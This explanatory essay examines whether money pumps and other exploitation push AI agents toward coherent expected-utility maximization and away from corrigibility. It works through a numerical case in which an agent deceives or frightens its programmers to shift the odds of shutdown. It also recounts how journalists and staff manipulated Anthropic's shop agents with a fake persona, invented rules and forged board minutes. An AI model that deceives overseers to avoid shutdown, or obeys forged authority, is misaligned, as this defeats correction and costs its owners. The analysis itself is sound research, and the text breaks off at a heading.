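# Whether exploitation by adversaries and trading partners makes AI agents coherent, and what that means for deference

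## The claim that exploitation makes AI agents coherent

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty. They conclude that an agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency can willingly make a series of choices that guarantees it a loss. Philosophers and economists have mostly used these arguments to work out which preferences are rational. In the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence began using them to predict how AI agents would behave. They reasoned that an AI agent with inconsistent preferences would keep losing money to whoever spotted the inconsistency, so the agent or its makers would fix it. After enough fixes, the agent would behave like an expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices amount to picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale.

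The prediction matters for AI safety because, according to a second argument, an expected-utility maximizer has reason to resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals. If both arguments are right, ordinary dealings with trading partners and swindlers would gradually make an AI agent less willing to accept correction.

### Preferences and the four axioms

An agent prefers A to B, in the sense used here, if it is disposed to choose A when it could have either. The options can be certain outcomes or gambles. Theorists call both "prospects", meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving an umbrella at home might be a prospect with a 20 percent chance of staying dry and an 80 percent chance of getting wet.

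That example comes from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2023), which works from four standard axioms. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so it never lacks a view. Transitivity means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it ranks some gamble between A and C above B and another below B, which rules out infinitely strong aversions.

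A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s connects these rules to numbers. An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it had given every outcome a score, its utility, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(act) = sum, over all possible states of the world, of (probability of the state) × (utility of the act's outcome in that state)

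Suppose staying dry with no umbrella to carry scores 10, getting wet scores 0, and carrying the umbrella scores 6 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is less than 6, so the agent takes the umbrella. The words "as if" matter because the theorem describes the agent's pattern of choices and doesn't require the scores to be stored inside the agent. From here on, coherence means having preferences that satisfy these axioms.

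### A three-dollar money pump

Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than a dollar's worth. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, and finally A for B plus $1. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered, even after paying the dollar. It ends up holding A again, $3 poorer, and nothing in its preferences prevents the trader from repeating the cycle. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent by its own preferences, that leaves it worse off than if it had made none.

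Preferences like these are less silly than they look. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher title when it costs only $500 in salary, but prefers the money when the gap is $1,000. These preferences form a cycle, so a dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can switch the candidate's contract three times, collecting $60 and returning the candidate to the original offer.

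An agent that foresees the whole series of swaps can avoid being exploited. It knows that if it holds B it will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave it with A and $3 poorer. It prefers to keep C, so it stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson gets around this by rearranging the offers. In his "upfront" version, the agent can first pay a small fee to keep A for good. If it refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept the last offer, so at the second offer it would take B, which it prefers to C. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B, and the agent pays. It could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers, but it predicts that it would accept a later one. If the agent's preferences stay cyclic under small changes in its wealth, a longer series of such offers can push the fee above a million dollars.

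Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a long popular version of the argument, for the explanatory website Arbital in 2017. Its central concept is the dominated strategy, which does strictly worse than some other available strategy. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her trades aren't consistent with any fixed exchange rate between the fruits, and she has lost three apples for nothing.

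Yudkowsky applies the same idea to risk with an adapted version of the Allais paradox, a well-known choice experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. But the second pair is the first pair offered only if a coin lands heads, so someone who makes both choices violates independence. Such a person will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin lands heads, another penny to switch back.

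The same argument applies to probabilities. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails will trade one apple for 0.8 of an apple if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because it values that deal at 1.04 apples. It loses 0.2 of an apple however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky concludes from these cases and the formal theorems behind them that all such arguments converge on one framework, expected utility. He considers it the best guess, "by default and barring special cases", about how an advanced machine intelligence would look to us. He acknowledges that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation.

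### From a possible loss to an actual repair

The losses described so far are hypothetical. A money-pump argument, as Gustafsson defines it, has to show that an otherwise rational agent with the faulty preferences would pay for something it could have kept for free "in some possible situation". One imagined case is therefore enough to support a verdict on rationality, but not a forecast about real agents. A decision tree can settle whether an incoherent agent could be pumped. Whether traders will find and pump the agents companies deploy, and whether those agents will change as a result, depends on what attackers know, what they can sell, and how engineers respond to losses.

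An early version of the claim appears in Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, and that other agents therefore push it toward rational behavior much as natural selection would. But he said that economic competition and evolution push agents to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. In his account, becoming a full expected-utility maximizer also requires a self-improving AI to inspect its own design and remove weaknesses nobody has yet exploited, provided this doesn't take too many resources.

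Yudkowsky described the repair itself in another Arbital essay, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales dates to 2015. In his example, an agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, but it prefers San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose. It pays $50 for a taxi to each city in turn and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. The agent or its programmers may notice the waste and try to change its behavior. They don't need to have heard of the axioms, only to see a particular loss as a problem. Yudkowsky saw this as "a path from incoherent non-advanced agents to coherent advanced agents". But he also noted that some kinds of training might reliably overlook a certain incoherence, and that some incoherences might do so little damage that nobody would spend even a little computing power on fixing them.

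Written out in order, the argument is a causal chain with five links:

1. An adversary or trading partner finds an inconsistency in the agent's preferences and profits from it.
2. The agent, its maker or its owner notices the loss.
3. One of them repairs the agent.
4. The repair makes the agent's preferences more coherent in general.
5. The gain in coherence weakens the agent's deference, its acceptance of instructions, corrections and shutdown from its principals (the people or bodies whose instructions it is meant to follow) even where its own judgment differs.

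Each of these can fail while the others hold. The programmers in the taxi story could forbid more than one ride a day, which would stop most of the waste but leave the circular tastes unchanged. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, considers what an agent would need in order to reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the flaw, which may lie in a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to be worth acting on. The agent has to be able to change its own preferences. The prospect of loss also has to move it toward coherence, which isn't guaranteed, because an agent that liked each of three trades might infer that losing $3 is fine, since the loss is the sum of three good deals. AI Impacts calls the resulting tendency "coherence pressure",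 a useful term for anything that tends to make an agent's choices more coherent, whether it comes from exploiters, engineers or the agent itself.

### Why a coherent agent might resist correction

The last step in the argument relies on a MIRI paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction and sets out four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

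By default, an expected-utility maximizer does not defer to people who want to shut it down or change its goals, even if it has no wish to survive. Omohundro's example was a chess robot. It plays no more games once someone turns it off, so shutdown is a bad outcome by its own scoring. A change of goals is also bad by that scoring, because an agent that maximizes one thing expects to get less of it if its programmers make it maximize another.

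The obvious fix is to write shutdown into the utility function, so that the agent scores points for its ordinary work while nobody has pressed the button and for shutting down once somebody has. The trouble is in setting the scores. Say that ordinary work is worth 10, shutdown after a press is worth 2, and the programmers are as likely as not to press. If the agent leaves the matter alone it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it deceives them, at a cost of 1 to its work, and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. So it deceives them. Now raise the value of shutdown to 20. Leaving the matter alone is worth 15, but frightening the programmers, again at a cost of 1, so that they press nine times in ten is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. (The numbers are invented; Soares and colleagues prove the general result in both directions.)

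Making shutdown worth exactly as much as ordinary work removes both temptations in this small example. The balance does not last, according to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reprints material written to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each time the agent's work suffers a setback, shutdown again becomes worth more than continuing to work.

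Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their conditions, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. MIRI's researchers go further and call corrigibility "anti-natural" in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the same online material for the book. They argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguard is another obstacle whenever it stands between the agent and its goal. On this view, deference has to be an exception to the agent's general competence, which makes it fragile.

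One reader of the LessWrong post objected that the axioms describe humans, states, corporations and language models badly, so a problem posed in terms of perfect maximizers may be an artifact of the model. Another replied that these are still the best theorems available for rational agents, and that nobody discards Newton's predictions because his theory has holes. The objection has some force against the fifth link in particular. Soares and colleagues start with an agent that already maximizes a goal that shutdown would frustrate. They do not show that an agent becomes slightly less deferential as it becomes slightly more coherent, which the chain requires.

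### Bales's reconstruction

Bales breaks the prediction into three premises and thinks all three are false. The first, Exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss. The second, Avoidance, is that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, will not be open to such trades. Together, these two premises imply that such systems will act as if maximizing expected utility. The third, Informativeness, is that knowing this would help anyone predict what the systems will do.

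The exploitation argument doesn't establish continuity, because nobody has found a money pump for that axiom. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of some dreaded outcome, and the same penny to remove a 1 percent risk, or one in a million. That is odd, but each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent faces no sure loss. Gustafsson, who defends pumps for the other three axioms, also found only something close to a pump for continuity. (Elliott Thornley disputes the pump for completeness as well; Bales suspects that it works.) The lack of a pump for continuity is the least damaging of the objections. Bales himself points out that a theorist can drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption, and still have a workable formal model.

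His case against Avoidance weakens the chain more, because it concerns what happens to real agents. Company boards operate under harsh competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board as a whole has cyclic preferences although no member does. Apparently, either these cycles cost companies too little to be worth fixing or voting has benefits that outweigh the cost. Bales admits that the comparison is loose, and then considers the benefits and costs of repairing incoherent preferences.

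Immunity to money pumps benefits an agent only if someone would otherwise use one against it. That person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. For example, someone who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit a cycle that involves trading it. *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier critique of Omohundro, made the similar point that an agent open to exploitation in theory need not be exploited much. Coherence also doesn't protect against most of the ways people actually exploit each other. Fraudsters give their victims false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than the other side, so an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still lose everything to either.

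Making its preferences coherent takes effort that an agent could spend on, say, understanding financial markets. Exact expected-utility maximization is computationally intractable for any agent with a detailed picture of the world. An agent may also have reasons to keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor without the cycle, which prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, and the designer, which prefers C to A, will regard that as paying to make things worse.

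Bales objects to Informativeness on the grounds that any behavior fits some utility function, so we can predict nothing from the label "maximizer" until we know which utility functions AI systems are likely to have.

### What survives the objections

The best reply to Bales's objections is that coherence arguments only need to make some behavior more likely, not rule any out. Katja Grace made this point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She wrote before Bales's paper and was answering a version of his last objection, but her point applies to the others too.

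Her example is an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. If the bot prefers better memberships and prefers keeping money, but weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has lost by its own standards, though an outsider could always say it wanted exactly this sequence. That loss gives both the bot and its owner a reason to change how it chooses. Grace lists three ways such reasons take effect: the agent reforms itself, its makers or a selection process reform it, or more coherent agents outcompete it.

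Yudkowsky argues in his essay on optimized agents that an agent can fall short of perfect coherence as long as it has no flaws that people can predict and that do enough damage to notice. A flaw simple enough for a person to predict should be easy for a capable agent to remove. Bales accepts something close to this. His weaker version of Avoidance holds that the need to avoid exploitation will push AI toward being an expected-utility maximizer, mostly in situations it is likely to meet and most of all where the risk of exploitation is serious.

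There is fair agreement on the direction of the push toward coherence, but its strength is unknown. AI Impacts allowed that it might be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace observes that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais problem, after hundreds of thousands of years in which coherence would presumably have helped them. She warns against reading too much into that for AI, since the strength of the push depends on how hard it is for an agent to become more coherent, which depends on the mechanisms available for doing so.

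## Money pumps, exploitable strategies and manipulation

An agent can lose value to others in at least four ways. A trader can exploit a cycle in its preferences, an opponent can learn to predict its moves, a fraudster can give it false information or false orders, and a better negotiator can talk it into a poor price. Only the first depends on incoherent preferences, though all four losses may look similar in the accounts. An agent that satisfied all four axioms could still suffer the other three, and its owner could prevent them without making its preferences more coherent.

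The example for all of them is a small shop run by an AI agent. The shop has a lamp on sale for $20. The wholesaler will take the lamp back for $12, so any sale above $12 is better than no sale.

### Money pumps

Suppose the shopkeeper has circular preferences like those in the three-dollar pump. It prefers a radio to the lamp, a clock to the radio, and the lamp to the clock. A customer who brings in a radio and a clock can take $3 from the shopkeeper in three swaps.

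Apart from those preferences, the customer doesn't need to know anything that the shopkeeper doesn't. Gustafsson argues that for a money-pump argument to be convincing, the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. He also holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first trade to the last, so a salesman who changes a customer's tastes between offers hasn't built a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes a similar distinction for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and a bookmaker can construct one from the agent's probabilities alone. The loss therefore reveals a defect in the agent rather than the bookmaker's superior factual knowledge.

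Like the cap on taxi rides, a rule against taking back an item it has just traded away would stop the shopkeeper's losses without correcting the preferences that cause them. To correct those, someone has to change them, for instance by making the shopkeeper rank the lamp above the radio.

Inconsistent beliefs can also let a trader with no inside information run a money pump. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an abstract example that could describe a delivery to the shop. On Monday the shopkeeper sees a 90 percent chance that the goods will arrive on time, a 10 percent chance that they will be late but intact, and no chance that they will be late and damaged. Yet if it hears on Tuesday that the van is late, it will put the chance of damage at 10 percent.

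A trader offers the shopkeeper a contract for 5 cents. It pays the shopkeeper $1 if the goods come late and intact, and costs the shopkeeper $9 if they come late and damaged. On Monday the contract looks worth 0.1 × $1 = 10 cents, so the shopkeeper buys it. On Tuesday it looks worthless whether or not the van is late. If the van is on time, the contract pays nothing, and if the van is late, it is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9 = 0. So the shopkeeper sells it back for a penny, losing 4 cents to a trader who didn't need to know anything about the van.

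Incoherence can be hard to distinguish from ignorance. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be only 90 percent sure that it is true. On a strict reading of the probability axioms, that is incoherent, because a necessary truth should get probability 1, and a bookmaker who knows the theorem can win money from the doubter with certainty. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a doubt may fairly reflect the person's evidence. The remedy is to learn some mathematics, which is different from making one's preferences more consistent.

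### Exploitable strategies

Game theorists use the word "exploitability" for a different weakness. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The value of such a game is the best average payoff a player can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the gap between that value and the strategy's worst-case payoff, which is what it earns against the opponent best suited to beating it:

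exploitability = (value of the game) − (average payoff against the best opponent)

If a strategy's exploitability is 0, an opponent gains nothing by knowing it in advance.

In rock-paper-scissors with $1 at stake, the value is 0, because both players have the same options and neither can guarantee a profit. Take a player who shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always shows paper beats the rocks, draws with the papers and loses to the scissors, so the player's average result is

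0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25

Always playing paper is the best reply to this player, because always playing rock would only break even and always playing scissors would lose. The player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per game, or about $25 over a hundred games.

There may be nothing wrong with this player's preferences. It prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and it scores these outcomes 1, 0 and −1. If it believes its opponent is equally likely to show each hand, every strategy has an expected score of 0, so favoring rock is as good as anything else. The player is then maximizing expected utility correctly, given a mistaken belief about its opponent. It could remove the weakness by showing each hand a third of the time, without changing its preferences.

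The converse also holds. The shopkeeper with circular preferences among lamps, radios and clocks could still play rock-paper-scissors in a way no opponent can exploit, by rolling a die to choose each hand with equal probability. Its preferences among those goods don't affect the game. So an agent can be exploitable in the game theorist's sense without being vulnerable to a money pump, and vice versa.

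Cyclic preferences can have the structure of rock-paper-scissors, where each item beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose the shopkeeper compares two lotteries by which is more likely to give it the item it prefers. A lottery with a one-third chance of each item then ties with every alternative, so the shopkeeper has no reason to pay to exchange it. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use this as a reply to the money pump, which works only by offering the items in separate pairs and leaving out the lotteries.

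The reply works best for things that an agent can divide. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates are choosing a national budget, and majorities prefer proposal A to B, B to C, and C to A. On their assumptions about how delegates judge compromises, no majority prefers any other budget to one made up of one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. A lottery over whole items protects the agent only until the draw, because once the shopkeeper is holding an actual clock, a trader can start offering swaps again.

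To exploit a strategy, an opponent has to know it or play against it often enough to learn it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning to exploit a strategy through play. If one player's strategy stays fixed, that player becomes part of the environment, so a program can learn to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning, much as it would learn to solve a maze. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against strong Go programs. The attackers could query the programs but had no access to their internal weights.

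An agent can be very exploitable and still do tolerably against a good opponent. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent that lost an average of 0.72 per game to a program trained with a standard equilibrium-seeking method. An opponent trained purely to beat that agent won about 2.2 per game, averaged over the two seats. Measured exactly, the agent was slightly more exploitable than one that plays at random. The gap can be this wide because a good opponent may not adjust to the other player's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays each hand a third of the time breaks even on average against a player who chooses rock too often. Adjusting is risky, since someone who always plays paper loses every game to anyone who switches to scissors.

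Exploitability is also a crude measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs, which would distinguish the two programs.

The equivalent in the shop would be a rule that marks any unsold item down to $15 at four o'clock on Fridays. A customer who has noticed the rule waits and saves $5 on the lamp. A shopkeeper that cares only about profit could coherently adopt this rule if it thought that few customers would notice. Varying the time of the markdown, or dropping it, would end the loss. The formula doesn't carry over exactly, because a sale can benefit both sides. The customer wants a cheap lamp, and getting one doesn't always do the shop the most harm.

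### Manipulation through false beliefs and false authority

Bales noted that fraud also works on coherent agents. Suppose a customer sends the shopkeeper a forged notice stating that the wholesaler has recalled the lamp and will no longer refund it. The lamp is worth $2 as scrap if the notice is genuine and still worth $12 if it is false. The shopkeeper considers the notice 90 percent likely to be genuine, so it values the lamp at 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $12 = $3. When the customer offers $5, selling maximizes expected utility, but the shop loses at least $7 because the notice is forged.

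To do this, the forger needs to know what the shopkeeper accepts as evidence and how it will act on it. An inconsistency in the shopkeeper's preferences wouldn't help. The shopkeeper's mistake is trusting a channel that an interested party can write to, and it can fix this by checking the claim against a source the customer doesn't control, such as the wholesaler. It could satisfy every coherence axiom both before and after that change.

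False authority exploits the agent's deference. This time the customer sends a message that appears to come from the shop's owner, telling the shopkeeper to give the lamp to the next person who asks for it. The shopkeeper complies because it defers to the owner, even if it knows exactly what the lamp is worth and thinks the order is foolish. The impostor only has to know whom the agent obeys and what a normal instruction looks like.

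Technically, the shopkeeper has a false belief here too, about who sent the message, but better information about lamps would not have helped it. It needed a way to confirm the sender, or a limit on what a single message can authorize. Language models are exposed to this kind of attack because instructions and ordinary information both reach them as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model was only supposed to read. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an account of an experiment in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's staff, lists prompt injection among the security concerns for future markets of agents.

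Losses from false authority could weaken an agent's deference without making its preferences more coherent. An owner who has lost a few lamps to impostors may make the shopkeeper more reluctant to follow orders in general, which would also make the shopkeeper harder to correct. Checking who sent each order would stop the same thefts without weakening the real owner's authority.

### Getting the worse end of a deal

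A customer who would have paid $20 for a lamp haggles the price down to $13. The wholesaler would have refunded the shop $12, so the shop gains $1 from the sale and the customer gains $7. This isn't a money pump, because the shop, though it did badly, is still better off than with no sale. To get this price, the customer needed a guess at how low the shopkeeper would go, or more patience than the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper may have conceded too early or misjudged what the customer would pay, and the remedy for either mistake is better bargaining.

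Anthropic recorded a clear case of this when its staff's agents traded in several parallel versions of the same market, with different Claude models representing the same people. An agent running on the smaller Haiku 4.5 sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another version, an agent running on the more capable Opus 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Both prices were acceptable to both sides. Participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically whichever model had made them, so this sort of loss can easily go unnoticed, which would break the chain at its second link.

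A negotiator can also get a poor price because its bargaining position is weak, even if it negotiates well. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that every model tested got worse outcomes as a buyer under monopoly. In one scenario from *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a buyer with a growing family has a target of $225,000 for a house, a limit of $235,000 and no other seller to talk to. That buyer might pay the full $235,000 without making any mistake, and a second seller would help it more than a better model would.

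### Telling the cases apart in a transaction record

A ledger entry that reads "lamp, $13" could come from any of several causes. The customer may have waited for a markdown, forged a notice, or haggled well. To tell them apart, an investigator has to ask which change would have prevented the loss. That takes more than prices: the investigator needs the messages the agent received, the rules it was following and, ideally, a copy of the agent to rerun. The checks work best in this order:

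1. **Was the agent deceived?** Rerun each losing trade with the false claims corrected and the true sender shown. If the agent now refuses, someone manipulated it. These trades should come out of the record before the next check, because an agent that hears on Monday that lamps are junk and on Tuesday that they are precious will seem to have circular tastes.
2. **Do the remaining trades form a circle?** If the agent paid to get back what it started with, and neither its information nor its needs changed along the way, it has been money-pumped.
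3. **Did the other side profit from a pattern?** Rerun the agent with the timing or order of its moves varied. If the loss shrinks, its strategy was exploitable.
4. **Was each deal still better than walking away?** If so, the agent probably bargained badly or had a weak position. Putting a different negotiator in its place tests for bad bargaining, and adding a rival buyer or seller tests for a weak position.

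The second check is easy when the record consists of swaps. The circle is harder to see when the record consists of purchases at changing prices. To find it, economists assume that a buyer who picks one basket of goods when another costs less prefers the one it picked.

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example that could describe the shop's restocking. In week one the shopkeeper spends $11 on one bulb, one battery and two fuses, when one bulb, two batteries and one fuse would have cost $8. In week two, after prices change, it spends $9 on the second basket, when the first would have cost $7. Each week it passed over the cheaper basket, so its two choices contradict each other. A trader who could buy each basket in the week it was cheaper, and supply it in the other week at the price the shopkeeper paid, would spend $15 and take in $20. The $5 profit is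 a quarter of the shopkeeper's spending, a fraction economists call the money pump index.

Longer circles are too numerous to list, since twenty-five purchases allow more than a trillion possible circles of ten steps. Kader instead estimates the average index from random samples, and tried this on the grocery records of 396 households whose choices contained contradictions. The results closely matched those from circles of four steps or fewer, so checking only the short circles may give nearly the same answer.

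A circle in the purchases shows that a trader could have made a profit, but whether one did must be checked separately. The circle may also have an innocent cause, such as the shop really needing more fuses one week. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when language models take such consistency tests, the results depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject matter. A rerun is therefore good evidence only if it uses the same model and instructions as the original sale, and several repetitions are safer than one.

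## What AI agents have lost in shops, markets and negotiations

The fullest public account of an AI agent losing money concerns a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets of snacks and a self-checkout iPad. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

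### Metal cubes and discount codes

Claudius lost money, and the steepest drop came from buying a lot of metal cubes and then selling them for less than it had paid. Anthropic recounts that an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal too, and Claudius quoted prices without research. Claudius was simply trading badly, and none of the four kinds of loss fits this well. The cubes never came back to Claudius through a circle of trades, and nobody had to lie about them or learn a pattern first. The sales were also worse than no sale at all, unlike the $13 lamp, which was only a poor bargain. Claudius traded badly even when no customer stood to gain. When it was offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind.

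The discounts are closer to exploitation, because customers talked Claudius into them. They persuaded it to issue discount codes, used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and got some items free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Claudius tended to give way when people pressed it, and anyone who had seen this could do the same, so its bargaining was an exploitable strategy in the loose sense that applies to shops. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

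One episode does look like incoherence. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop the discount codes, but brought them back within days. A money pump would need someone to trade both before and after a reversal, for example by buying a cube at the discounted price and selling it back at the full one, and Anthropic mentions nobody who did. The customers gained only the discount. The failed correction is more relevant to whether exploitation makes agents coherent, because Claudius went back to the discounts even after someone had noticed the loss, explained it and got Claudius to agree.

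### A manager, a checklist and a stolen election

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop as Claudius. Anthropic didn't train a model to run a shop in either phase, and it added no new defenses against trickery in the second. Apart from the newer models, the improvements came from instructions and tools. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius also got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before placing an order.

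One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business opened branches in New York and London. A second agent, which designed branded merchandise, made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, helped by a laser-etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

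Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity had only shifted from discounts to other forms. Because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, the fall in discounts overstated the improvement.

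It is unclear how much of the drop in discounts Seymour caused. Better prompts had also made Claudius less willing to give discounts, and the staff had begun to tire of asking. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

The staff later tricked Claudius during a vote on what to call the new chief executive. An employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to take control back from Mihir.

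This manipulation turned a false belief about some votes into false authority over the shop. Counting the votes would have prevented it. It didn't involve a preference cycle, and neither did employees' attempts to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. Those employees were betting that Claudius didn't know what gold cost. Another employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead at $0.65 a pound, a middle estimate from a quick look at suppliers, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States. If the contract had been legal, a customer who knew the onion trade could have profited by knowing more than the agents did.

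### The newsroom's forged board minutes

In November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders try both setups. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000 and was allowed to spend up to $80 per purchase. The columnist Joanna Stern described the three-week test in an article that To Vima republished.

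The version from the first phase enforced its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Over more than 140 messages, one persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

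The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, restored the prices and for a while refused all requests to cut them. The journalist who had invented the Soviet past came back with a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation devoted partly to the staff's fun, and with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who gave in after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

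Nearly all of this was manipulation, mostly through false claims of authority. The agents gave the stock away because they believed the company's rules or its board required it. Adding a supervisor didn't help, because Claudius passed the forged order to Seymour and neither agent could ask the real owners.

The result is weaker evidence about ordinary customers, because these customers were journalists whom Anthropic had invited to try to break the system. The head of Anthropic's red team also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's users get. Anthropic and Andon Labs suspect that the model lost track of its goals because too much conversation had accumulated in its working memory.

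### Bad deals that nobody noticed

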